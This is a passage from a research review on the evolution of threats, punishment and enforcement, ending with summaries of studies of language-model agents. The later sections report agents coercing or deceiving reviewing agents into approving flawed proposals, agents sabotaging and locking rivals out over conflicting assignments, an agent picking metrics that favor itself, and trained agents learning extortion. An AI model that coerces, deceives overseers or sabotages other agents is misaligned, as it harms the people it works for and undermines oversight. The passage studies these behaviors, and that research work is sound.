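| 3 | 67% | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| 20 | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

A few enforcers can protect many agents if each threat has many witnesses. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* applies the same reasoning to agents that punish only occasionally. In a group of 25 whose members each punish 10% of the time, the chance that someone will punish a free rider is about 90%.

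### Who pays for punishing

Punishing threateners has the same weakness as refusing them. Suppose one bystander watches each meeting, and an enforcer loses 1 by imposing a fine of 3. If threateners are as likely to be enforcers as anyone else, the share of enforcers changes exactly as the share of refusers did in the threat game, so each failed invasion leaves fewer enforcers to meet the next. With heavier fines, the share of enforcers falls less because threateners die out sooner. When threateners make up 10% of a population in which 90% of agents are enforcers, defeating them lowers the share of enforcers by 1.5 percentage points with a fine of 3, but by less than 0.1 points with a fine of 20.

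Once threats have stopped, willingness to punish can be lost through drift, as refusal can. Heavier fines also reduce the risk that this drift makes threats profitable again. With a fine of 3, threats become profitable when the share of enforcers falls to two thirds. With a fine of 20, the share must fall to 10%. If the share starts at 90%, the chance that it falls to the threshold before it reaches 100% is 30% with a fine of 3 and 11% with a fine of 20.

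Perc and Szolnoki (2015), in *A double-edged sword*, study competition between punishers and ordinary agents, which neither commit crimes nor punish them. The agents occupy a square grid and play an inspection game with their neighbors. A criminal gains β from an ordinary agent, which loses β. A criminal that meets a punisher is also fined 1. Punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by α and brings a reward of γ.

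When the reward is small, criminals dominate. With larger rewards and moderate values of β, the three types displace one another in a cycle. Punishers defeat criminals, ordinary agents outperform punishers because punishing lowers a punisher's payoff, and criminals exploit ordinary agents. A still larger reward increases the number of ordinary agents. They never receive it themselves, but they benefit from the punishers it supports. Ordinary agents and criminals therefore both persist.

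Perc and Szolnoki also included punishers who bore only a third or two thirds of the full cost and received a proportionally smaller reward. At low values of β, the mildest punishers displaced the stricter ones, even though only the stricter ones could drive out the criminals, and criminals spread to about 46% of the population. Criminals were least common, at about 27%, when β was 0.7 and both kinds of punisher survived. The stricter punishers kept the criminals' payoffs down, while the milder ones competed better with everyone else.

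### When criminals can retaliate

Punishers may also face retaliation from the agents they punish. In *Cooperation and punishment in an adversarial game*, Short, Brantingham and D'Orsogna (2010) model victims who risk retaliation when they report a theft. Each agent starts a round with 1, and a thief takes 0.3 from a random victim. If the victim reports the theft, the chance of conviction equals the share of five other randomly chosen agents who are willing to testify. A conviction returns the victim's 0.3 and leaves the thief with 0.4. Without a conviction, the thief keeps the 0.3 and retaliates, and the victim loses another 0.2.

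After each crime, the thief or the victim, whichever ended up with less, copies one of the two and is more likely to copy the one with the higher payoff. An agent that copies the victim stops stealing, even if the victim was also a thief.

Short and colleagues focus particularly on informants, which steal but also report and testify against other thieves. In simulations with 100 agents and no informants, crime never disappeared if fewer than about 35 agents were honest reporters and the rest were thieves that did not report. With 34 reporters, turning one of the 66 thieves into an informant ended crime in about 36% of runs. Turning an honest reporter into an informant instead worked equally well, even though it added a thief.

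Informants can spread in a criminal population because they have the same income as thieves while making it riskier for others to steal. But the copying rule also helps them spread, because it turns many losers into honest agents regardless of which strategy would give them the highest payoff. *Crime, punishment, and evolution in an adversarial game* (McBride, Kendall and colleagues, 2015) therefore analyzes a similar game in which agents switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff. In this game, the chance of conviction equals the share of the whole population that reports.

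Suppose each agent has 100 and a thief takes 30, of which it can use only 24. An unsuccessful report costs the victim another 30 in retaliation. A convicted thief must return 30 and pay a fine of 30. Reporting then pays if the share of reporters is above

30/(30 + 30) = 50%,

and stealing pays if it is below

√(24/(30 + 30)) ≈ 63%.

The square root appears because a thief loses only if the victim reports and the report succeeds. The probability of each event equals the share of reporters.

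If nobody steals, the share of reporters can drift down. When it falls to 63%, stealing becomes worthwhile again, but victims still gain by reporting, so the number of reporters recovers. If the fine is 90, stealing isn't worthwhile until fewer than 45% report. By then, reporting is too risky, and the remaining reporters stop. A harsher fine can therefore make the eventual collapse worse, because it deters stealing until too few reporters are left for their numbers to recover.

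The recovery also depends on informants, who steal but report other thieves. Informing is the best strategy between 50% and 63%. McBride and colleagues prove that if agents cannot be informants, the population always ends up with everyone stealing and nobody reporting.

Severe retaliation against victims can make any fine ineffective. If thieves can use half of what they take, this happens once retaliation makes a victim lose about 2.4 times as much as the theft did. A victim can't lose more than it has, so to leave enough for such retaliation, thieves would have to take no more than about 29% of what the victim has. Each thief would rather take more, and McBride and colleagues suggest that only organized criminals could hold back.

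D'Orsogna, Kendall and colleagues (2013), in *Criminal Defectors Lead to the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested the game in 16 sessions with students in California. In all 12 sessions in which students could choose to be informants, crime fell to a low level or was clearly falling toward one. In the four sessions without that option, theft prevailed. In one of these, the share of students who were honest reporters fell from 72% in the eighth and ninth rounds to 6% by the twentieth.

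*Social Pressure and Environmental Effects on Networks* (2017) found, in a related network model, that cooperation became much more widespread when defectors could also police others. On a square grid, cooperation could spread even if only about 5% of players policed others at the start. Threateners that punish their rivals may therefore help protect non-threatening agents.

### Advertising punishment

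Punishers can punish less often if others learn to fear them. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) models punishers that advertise each punishment they carry out. In its one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. Punishing takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the defector, and advertising takes another 1 from the punisher. Some defectors are fearful and cooperate with punishers that have advertised, but defect against everyone else.

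Among defectors that ignore advertising, silent punishers spread only if they make up more than 50% of the population, and advertising punishers only above 60%. The payoffs in Cimpeanu and Han's model imply that punishers decline below their threshold, so advertising only makes it harder for them to get started. Cimpeanu and Han, however, treat the higher threshold as a slight advantage for advertising punishers.

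Advertised punishment becomes worthwhile when there are fearful defectors. Punishers who advertise get a payoff of 1 from each other and from every fearful defector, while fearful defectors get nothing from each other. At these payoffs, even a few such punishers can spread if more than three quarters of defectors are fearful. If advertising is free, two thirds is enough.

Cimpeanu and Han also simulated 100 agents, including cooperators that never punish. Without advertising, cooperation became common only if punishment took more than three times as much from the defector's payoff as from the punisher's. When advertising took almost nothing from an agent's payoff, about 70% of agents cooperated once that ratio exceeded 1.5, and close to half cooperated even when punishers lost more than the defectors they punished. But average payoffs fell sharply when punishing greatly reduced the punisher's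 payoff.

Advertising helps punishers compete with other cooperators because fearful defectors spare only the punishers. This reduces the free-rider problem but leaves peaceful agents that don't punish with little protection. Yielders have the same problem when threateners can recognize refusers.

### Punishing on a neighbor's behalf

In the models of thieves and defectors so far, victims initiate most punishment. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) compares this with punishment by agents that have not been harmed. Each agent on a square grid plays a prisoner's dilemma with its eight nearest neighbors. In one version, punishers fine defectors among those eight. In the other, they fine defectors among the 16 agents one step further out, which have harmed the punishers' neighbors but not the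 punishers themselves.

Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. In the harder of two settings, a lone defector gets 1.2 and its partner loses 0.2, and cooperation dies out without punishment. The results for a fine of 0.2 depend heavily on the cost of imposing it:

| Cost of imposing a fine of 0.2 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Indirect punishment produces full cooperation |
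| Below 0.04 | Indirect punishment can produce more cooperation than direct punishment |
| Above 0.1 | Cooperation disappears under indirect punishment |
| Above 0.15 | Cooperation disappears under direct punishment too |

Indirect punishers can fine twice as many agents as direct punishers can. When they surround a group of defectors, each defector at the edge receives many fines. When defectors surround them, they lose payoff on many punishments, few of which fall on the defectors at the border. Indirect punishers can therefore be more effective than direct punishers if punishing reduces their own payoff only slightly, but they die out sooner if it reduces their payoff a lot.

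Raising the fine does not always help indirect punishers. At a cost of 0.03, a fine of 0.1 was enough to establish cooperation, but as the fine rose, cooperators that didn't punish displaced the punishers, and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation returned only when the fine exceeded 0.58. Direct punishment eliminated defectors at a fine of 0.26, while indirect punishment needed a fine of 0.66.

Defectors can sometimes help punishers in such populations. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards*, found that some remaining defectors can greatly speed up the victory of punishing cooperators over non-punishing ones. This happens because agents interact with those near them. If everyone met at random, free-riders would benefit from the punishers as much as the punishers do.

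### Making enforcement pay

Enforcers can also survive if punishing benefits them. In *When Punishment Pays*, punishers benefit because defectors respond to punishment by changing their behavior. When punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the defector's by 3, both cooperation and punishment spread in a population that started with neither. About 48% of agents came to cooperate and punish, while 46% cooperated without punishing. An enforcer that may never meet the threatener again would have to get this benefit from others that hear about the punishment.

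A population can instead contribute in advance to an institution that carries out punishment. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) points out that the institution can identify members who don't contribute even when nobody is defecting. If it punishes them, they do worse by not contributing, so support for the institution doesn't drift away in peaceful times. No member has to act as an enforcer, but nearly everyone has to contribute. The model doesn't let agents opt out of the institution's authority.

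*Sanctions as honest signals* finds that not everyone needs to contribute, because agents that pay for a sanctioning institution can coexist stably with opportunists, who adapt their behavior to the sanctions they expect. The institution collects its funds before agents make their other choices, so its budget is better evidence that it will punish than an individual's promise to do so.

Enforcers may also take money from wrongdoers. *Blackmailing* (Watve, Damle and colleagues, 2011) models couples in which either partner may have affairs. Some agents watch for affairs, at a small cost to themselves, and gossip about them, which leads to social punishment. They can recover this cost by demanding money from cheats in return for silence.

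Policing persists in this model only if the maximum income from blackmail exceeds the cost of watching. The punishment for cheating must also exceed the benefit cheaters still get despite policing and their partners' precautions. Under these conditions, faithful and unfaithful strategies coexist in cycles. Without blackmail, both policing and faithfulness die out.

In the main example, blackmail adds at most 0.08 to an agent's payoff and policing subtracts 0.01. The gain from blackmail is proportional to the square of the share of cheats, because an affair requires two willing people. Policing therefore spreads only while more than about 35% of the population cheats. Below that share, agents stop policing, and cheating eventually returns.

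A similar arrangement could restrain threateners, because bribing an enforcer reduces a threatener's income just as a fine does. But the enforcers would then depend on having enough threateners to blackmail. Their demands would also count as threats whenever exposing an agent that refused to pay would leave the enforcer worse off.

### Punishment for other purposes

The fine condition assumes that enforcers punish only threateners. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that people often punish to compete with others rather than to deter wrongdoing. In one public goods experiment, free-riders punished as much as cooperators did. In some societies, cooperators are almost as likely as defectors to be punished. In another experiment, a player could steal from a partner, and the victim lost the same amount in every condition. Victims punished mainly when the theft left the thief better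 off than the victim.

If enforcers behave in this way, a poor threatener may escape punishment while a prosperous agent that never threatens does not. Suppose agents that make no threats still pay the fine with probability s₀. In a population where nobody refuses, deterrence then requires

(s − s₀)f > d.

With a demand of 2 and a fine of 4, enforcers must fine threateners more than 50% of the time to deter threats, provided they never fine anyone else. If they also fine peaceful agents 20% of the time, they must fine threateners more than 70% of the time. If enforcers choose their targets at random, no fine deters threats.

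Raihani and Bshary also note that punishment often provokes retaliation when the target can identify the punisher. Most models in which costly punishment evolves rule out retaliation and the punishment of cooperators. In models that allow them, punishment typically fails to support cooperation.

Punishment may work better when enforcers don't profit from it. In an experiment in Liberia, punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee instead of benefiting from the punishment. In Uganda, people were more than twice as likely to increase their cooperation after punishment by an elected monitor as after punishment by a randomly chosen one. However, the overall evidence that central authorities do better than individual punishers is mixed. A flat fee also removes the income that sustains enforcers in the blackmail model, so someone else has to pay them.

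### Defending peace without making threats

An agent that punishes threateners without announcing it beforehand can still be non-threatening in the strict sense, although advertising its past punishments comes close to making a deterrent threat. An institution that fines members for not paying their dues also makes a demand backed by harm. Its members may never threaten anyone themselves, but they support an enforcer that does.

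Rewarding restraint avoids this difficulty. A reward of b, given with probability s to agents that pass up a chance to threaten, deters threats when sb exceeds (1 − r)d − rk, just as a fine would. But as more agents are deterred, enforcers have to give more rewards, whereas they would have to impose fewer fines. If 99% of agents make no threats, enforcers need to punish only the remaining 1%, but rewards are due to the other 99%. Watve and colleagues add that people can leave it to others to provide the rewards, so the free-rider problem returns.

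*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) compares rewards and punishments on a grid. Cooperators that rewarded others advanced into defectors' territory faster than punishers did, but ended up coexisting with the defectors. Punishers stayed close together, which slowed their advance, but they eventually eliminated the defectors.

Agents can also refuse to deal with threateners. Raihani and Bshary report that outside the laboratory, people often withhold help from offenders, avoid them or expel them instead of making sacrifices to harm them. Watve and colleagues point out that leaving an unfaithful partner need not be a sacrifice if the person leaving expects to do better with someone else.

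To see how this would work in the threat game, suppose each meeting also gives both agents a gain of g from trade, and everyone yields. A threatener then earns g + 1 on average from an agent that deals with it and nothing from one that stays away. If a share v of agents avoid threateners, threatening is unprofitable when

(1 − v)(g + 1) < g, or v > 1/(g + 1).

When trade is worth 3, threatening is no longer profitable once a quarter of agents avoid threateners. An agent with nobody else to trade with does better to stay, because by leaving it would lose 3 in trade to avoid losing 1 to the threat. But if it loses less than 1 in finding a peaceful partner, it gains by leaving. Agents that choose their partners then earn more than those that deal with everyone, as long as there are threateners. In peaceful times, partner choice can disappear through random drift even if it carries no disadvantage,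 but selection favors it again when threateners return.

This defense works only if agents can recognize threateners and threateners can't easily replace the partners they lose. If threateners can easily find new partners, avoidance does them little harm, and less selective agents receive more threats.

Opting out can help when no better partner is available. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) discusses a model in which agents can leave a joint project and work alone. In a population of defectors, agents that leave do better, and cooperators can then spread among those loners. This also allows punishers to increase from small numbers. Defectors can later return, so the population moves in a cycle. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes this as a case of a third strategy keeping the winner of a two-way contest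 from taking over.

In *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021), opting out protects cooperators from exploitation as long as it does not give them a worse reputation than defecting would. A buyer that depends on a single supplier lacks this protection. If it cannot bear the loss from refusing the supplier's demands, it needs other agents willing to punish the supplier for making them.

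## How language-model agents threaten, yield and refuse

The evolutionary models so far give each agent a fixed rule for making threats and answering them. An agent built on a language model, a program that produces text and can act through software tools, has no such rule written into it. Its behavior depends on its training, its instructions and the situation, so researchers have to place agents in conflicts and watch what they do.

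### Threats over a meeting time

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents schedule a one-hour meeting for two team leads in the same organization. Only one of the eight possible times suited both leads, and each lead's favorite time clashed with something in the other's calendar. When both agents had instructions to negotiate fairly, they nearly always settled on a compromise.

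In the coercion runs, the researchers told one agent to get its lead's favorite time through coercive pressure, and forbade it to give way or suggest alternatives. It could put a permanent negative review on the other lead's record, or report the other agent for misconduct, which might get that agent suspended. The other agent had its usual instructions. The coercing agent got its lead's favorite time in 53.5% of 2,359 runs, but 44.7% ended without a meeting. Every run without a meeting had reached the eight-message limit, so some of those targets might have given in with more messages.

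Smith and colleagues score the outcome for the coercing agent as 1 for its favorite time, 0.5 for an acceptable compromise and 0 for no meeting. It averaged 0.544 under coercion and 0.511 in ordinary negotiation. Compared with a compromise, a win gains 0.5 and a deadlock loses 0.5, so in the notation of the threat game d equals k, and coercion pays only while fewer than half of the targets refuse. The three target models fell on different sides of that threshold:

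| Target | Coercing agent gets its favorite time | No meeting | Change in coercing agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 13% | 83% | −0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 79% | 20% | +0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 73% | 26% | +0.19 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved mostly as a refuser and the other two mostly as yielders. On the same scale, a target gets nothing whether the meeting happens at the other side's favorite time or not at all. Refusing therefore leaves it worse off than yielding only if the bad review or the misconduct report matters to it. The coercing agent loses the meeting in a deadlock but loses nothing more by filing the review or report, whereas punishing in the threat game lowers the punisher's own payoff.

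### Holding out without threatening

The coercing agents' wins may have little to do with threats. The instruction to coerce raised the share of runs containing a stated threat by only about 43 percentage points, and agents scored at least as far above ordinary negotiation in runs without a threat as in runs with one. Smith and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gain to threats. Agents that repeatedly punished their target scored about 0.4 below ordinary negotiation, partly because agents have more occasion to punish targets that hold out.

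Models also differed greatly in how often they threatened when told to. The best figures come from three oversight tasks in the same study, in which one agent needed a reviewing agent to approve a flawed proposal. Every model won approval for some proposals that reviewers would normally have rejected, though coercion worked less well than persuasion or deception. The next table shows how often each model made threats in these tasks, and how the instruction to coerce changed its score in the scheduling task.

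| Coercing model | Oversight runs with a threat | Scheduling, against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scheduling, against Gemma 4 31B | Scheduling, against GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1% | −0.35 | +0.40 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | −0.32 | +0.43 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | −0.13 | +0.48 | +0.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | −0.29 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
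| Grok 4.20 | 100% | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

In the scheduling task, the two Claude models made threats in only about 4% and 1% of their runs, yet they gained against both yielding targets by insisting on their favorite time. An agent can therefore drive a hard bargain without threats. If the baseline is no meeting, an agent that refuses to move is stating its terms, not making a threat. Grok 4.20, which threatened in every oversight run, lost against all three targets. But the models differ in other ways, and Kimi K2.6 threatened nearly as often as Grok and did well, so the table doesn't show that threats backfire.

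Agents that had permission to lie did even better. They got their favorite time in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% of runs ended without a meeting. Selection for favorable deals might therefore spread deception before threats.

### Naming a threat and setting it aside

When reviewing agents rejected something after a threat, they pointed out the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both in nearly every rejection, and GPT-5.4 mini in a little over half. In 13% of its rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. Reviewers held to their judgment even when the threatened harm would fall on a named person, such as a young researcher whose tenure depended on the publication under review.

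Reviewers approved 943 proposals after a threat, and none of their messages gave the threat as a reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may have found the other agent's arguments convincing, or that the arguments may have given it a way to concede without appearing to back down. The threatener benefits from the approval either way, so what a target says about a threat is poor evidence of whether it is a refuser.

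When reviewing proposals, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini rejected most of those that came with threats, but when scheduling meetings, they gave in to most coercing agents. As reviewers, they had a policy or a research plan to check the proposal against, and the code-review policy stated that business pressure was irrelevant to how serious a flaw was. As schedulers, they had only their lead's preferences to defend. The share of refusers in a population of such agents could therefore change when people give them a different job, even if the models stay the same.

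### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The coercing agents in these tests had orders to coerce. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents had no such orders but did have conflicting assignments. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and observed the agents for four hours in each.

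With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic grouped the conflicts by outcome: force if one agent locked the others out, passivity if all but one refused to continue, truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict, and a fourth group for conflicts that never ended. In most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

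Agents reached a truce when they realized that the others had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. They often apologized, undid the damage and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead agreed to compare how well the program performed in each programming language, and the losers gave up their assignments. A truce can still be unfair. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust.

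Agents of Mythos 5's class often locked the others out before making peace, so the truces do not show that it was unable or unwilling to use force. An agent that has shut out its rivals can choose when to negotiate. In some runs, though, the winner had already ended the conflict by force, then reversed the outcome and agreed to a truce. An agent concerned only with completing its assignment would not have given up that victory.

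The agents attacked without first making a demand, so these were not threats in the strict sense. The conflict is closer to the Hawk-Dove game. The agents that gave up acted as Doves by declining to escalate, which let the one remaining agent finish the program in its own language. If users kept only the agents that completed their assignments, they would discard the ones that had behaved best.

An agent can also show restraint by no longer fighting and calling in a human. Unlike giving up, this does not hand the program to whichever agent is left. It works only if the human can restore order, much as an agent that yields needs enforcers willing to punish threateners.

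The experiment shows how each model behaves with copies of itself. Evolutionary stability also depends on how a newcomer does against the residents, but the experiment did not pair Mythos 5 with a model that fights to the end. Readiness to make truces could be a weakness against an opponent that breaks them.

Using copies of one language model also removes much of the variety that evolutionary models assume. Anthropic reports that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for a new branch of code. If most agents in a market ran on one model, nearly all of them might refuse a given threat, or nearly all yield to it. The share of refusers could then jump when the developer released a new version, whereas in the threat game it drifts by a few percentage points at a time.

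### Threats against something harmless

A target can also try to make failed threats less destructive. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies surrogate goals as a way to do this. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the person really cares about.

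Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to spend $500 to destroy $10,000 of his if he refuses. Bob lets an AI agent respond for him, and he makes it care just as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money. Alice can now threaten to burn the $500 instead. If the agent gives in, she still gets her $1,000. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she still loses $500, but Bob loses nothing.

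The arrangement does not change Alice's incentive to threaten. In the threat game, a threatener gains d − r(d + k) on average, and a surrogate goal does not change the demand (d), the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat (k) or the share of targets that refuse (r). With d = 2, h = 3, k = 1 and half of the targets refusing, a threatener gains 0.5 per threat on average, with or without surrogate goals. Surrogate goals reduce the average loss to the people behind the targets from 2.5 to 1. Threateners would therefore be just as common, but their failed threats would do less damage.

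Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in Alice losing nothing, since she then has no reason to resist the arrangement. A commitment never to give in would deprive her of income, and buying her off would require estimating how much her threats were worth. But she also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his property. If Alice then overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened his property anyway, his agent would be more likely to refuse, and Bob would be more likely to lose his $10,000.

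Alice must also believe that the agent really cares whether she burns money. Selection could undermine this belief. Bob loses $1,000 whenever his agent gives in to a harmless threat and nothing when it refuses, so people would do better with agents that only pretended to have the surrogate goal. If such agents spread, threateners would learn that threatening to burn money gets them nothing and go back to threatening real harm.

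### Testing surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios that GPT-4 had generated and they had corrected. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumors about the restaurant or to burn the same amount. A successful method would make the model as likely to give in to the second threat as to the first, without changing how it responded to the first.

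They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats. The third split the task into separate queries. The model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money, then translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then answered the translation in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals. The fourth was the same, except that a fine-tuned model did the translating.

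Fine-tuning and the separate queries both worked much better than the prompt. Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats slightly more closely, but the separate queries had fewer side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues measured these side effects in 1,216 situations where an agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The separate queries changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. If the first query finds no threat to burn money, the model answers exactly as it would have without the surrogate goal.

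The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 refused to translate threats so often that it gave usable results for only 55 of the scenarios. A newer model might follow the simple prompt better. More importantly, the threats were part of a written text, and no other agent chose which threat to make. The results show how to make a target treat the two threats alike, but not whether a threatener would notice and switch to the harmless one.

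### What short tests can show about dispositions

Before running their test, Oesterheld and colleagues had to change how the models responded to ordinary threats. Some models seemed never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on something the target had no reason to mind, as readily as to serious ones. The researchers expanded the prompt until the responses varied and the models were less inclined to give in to pointless threats. This was reasonable for testing surrogate goals, but it makes their figures weak evidence of how often these models would yield without the expanded prompt.

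*Agent properties for safe interactions*, an essay from researchers in cooperative AI, argues that short simulated games are generally weak evidence of how agents will behave elsewhere. Irrelevant changes in wording can change a model's choices. Famous games also appear in the training data, so a model may be repeating discussions of them. GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a reviewer than as a scheduler, which supports the concern that behavior in one context may not carry over to another.

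The essay also objects that language-model agents are not very good at pursuing goals, so an agent may cooperate only because it fails to see what it could gain by not cooperating. This objection is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic's agents have fought over a program for hours and found ways to shut each other out without being told to. A model may also recognize a test and change its behavior, which Smith and colleagues did not control for. They note that recognizing a test could make a model more careful, because of its safety training, or less careful, because nothing real is at stake.

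The essay separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do, and lists the use of coercion and vulnerability to exploitation as different properties. The scheduling task measures vulnerability fairly directly, because the target had no special instructions about threats. It is less informative about the tendency to threaten, because only agents ordered to coerce had the tools for it. The lack of threats in ordinary runs therefore doesn't show that the models would have refrained. A better test would give agents the means to threaten and a goal that threats would serve, then leave the choice to them. The vending-machine simulation came closer to this.

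Declining to threaten is better evidence of a non-threatening disposition when the model has been instructed to threaten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the task in 95% of the oversight runs that instructed it to coerce. In scheduling, it refused only 25% of the time but still hardly ever made a threat, so its reluctance to threaten carried over between settings better than its readiness to refuse.

The essay recommends measuring each property across many tasks. Simulations could then test whether agents with known properties produce the outcomes that theory predicts. For the threat game, researchers would measure how often a model threatens, punishes and yields, and calculate from those rates whether threats should spread. They would then check the prediction by letting a mixed population of agents interact.

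Even careful measurements would apply only to a model as its developer and user had set it up. According to the essay, current tendencies come largely from training models to be helpful and harmless, so agents trained for other purposes may behave differently. In the evolutionary models, a copy inherits its parent's disposition except for an occasional mutation, but someone who copies a successful language-model agent can keep the trained model and rewrite its instructions. A few sentences may be enough to turn a refuser into a yielder or a peaceful agent into one that threatens.

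## What selects among AI agents

Several processes could select among agents built on language models. Developers train models against other agents and reinforce the behavior that scores well. Researchers run tournaments in which strategies that beat the average get more places in the next round. Users and developers choose which models to run and which to retire based on what they notice and value, which may have little to do with threats.

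Selection among AI agents differs from the replicator dynamics in three ways. A few model families supply many nearly identical agents, so a strategy's share of the population can change abruptly when a new model is released. A developer can also redesign a model and bring back a disposition that had disappeared. Someone who picks a model because it writes good code also gets its attitude to threats, so a readiness to threaten could spread even if threats gain the agent nothing.

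### Training against other agents

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained two kinds of agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Naive learners adjust their strategy after each batch of games to raise their score, treating their partner's strategy as fixed. Learning-aware agents see a long series of games, so they can observe their partner learning. Training rewards them for their total score over the series, so they have a reason to give up points early if this teaches their partner to cooperate.

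Against naive learners, the learning-aware agents developed extortion strategies without being programmed to, even when they started out always defecting. In a version with neural networks, the learning-aware agents first reduced their partners' defection rate, then exploited those partners toward the end of the series.

When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they moved to cooperation, as each was learning from a partner that rewarded it for cooperating more. But while training groups that included naive learners reached stable cooperation, groups made up only of learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents in such a group no longer see anyone learn during a series, so they get no evidence that their own moves can change a partner's behavior.

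Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents collect apples that grow faster when someone cleans a river. Either agent can freeze the other for a while. The learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but shared the work more evenly with each other. An agent could use freezing to threaten a partner that won't clean. The researchers measured how often agents froze each other, but not whether they did it to enforce a demand.

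The learning-aware agents inferred which kind of partner they had from the partner's play. One trained agent can therefore cooperate with other learning-aware agents and extort simpler ones. A test that pairs a model only with copies of itself, as Anthropic's experiment with the three programming languages did, would miss the extortion.

### Tournaments that copy the winners

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat. Most tournaments began with two copies of each type and had five phases. After each phase, they multiplied each type's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the result and kept the total at 24.

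The table shows how two small, old models performed as the chance of a match ending after each round varied.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: final copies | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperative moves | GPT-4o mini: final copies | GPT-4o mini: cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 85% | 3 | 88% |
| 25% | 2 | 77% | 2 | 87% |
| 75% | 16 | 2% | 0 | 96% |

When most matches ended after one round, agents had little chance to retaliate. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was eliminated by the third phase. The other eight places went to a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. Since the survivors almost never cooperated, they must have earned about 1 per round, compared with the 3 that cooperators would have earned.

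At 25%, no type gained or lost a copy. This stability is partly due to rounding, because a type with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third. In the replicator dynamics, even the smallest advantage has an effect.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write whole strategies instead of choosing each move. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. Populations of twelve agents, in which every agent had one of these attitudes, then evolved until a single attitude had taken over. The table gives the range of results across the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

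| Starting population | Aggressive agents take over by chance alone | Takeovers without errors | Takeovers when 10% of moves go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

The cooperative strategies did well because they retaliated. Those that GPT-5.4 mini wrote under the plainest prompt always cooperated with each other but cooperated with aggressive strategies in less than 3% of rounds. They earned 3 points per round against each other, while aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 against them. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, which gave retaliation plenty of time to work.

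When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its own strategies, its aggressive agents took over in 23% of runs instead of 2%. But the rewritten strategies earned 2.4 per round from each other, up from 1.0, so they had improved largely by becoming less aggressive. Zúñiga Bolívar also mentions a study in which newer models made outcomes worse. That study used hundreds of agents and a different copying rule, so the advantage of cooperative strategies may not hold in larger populations.

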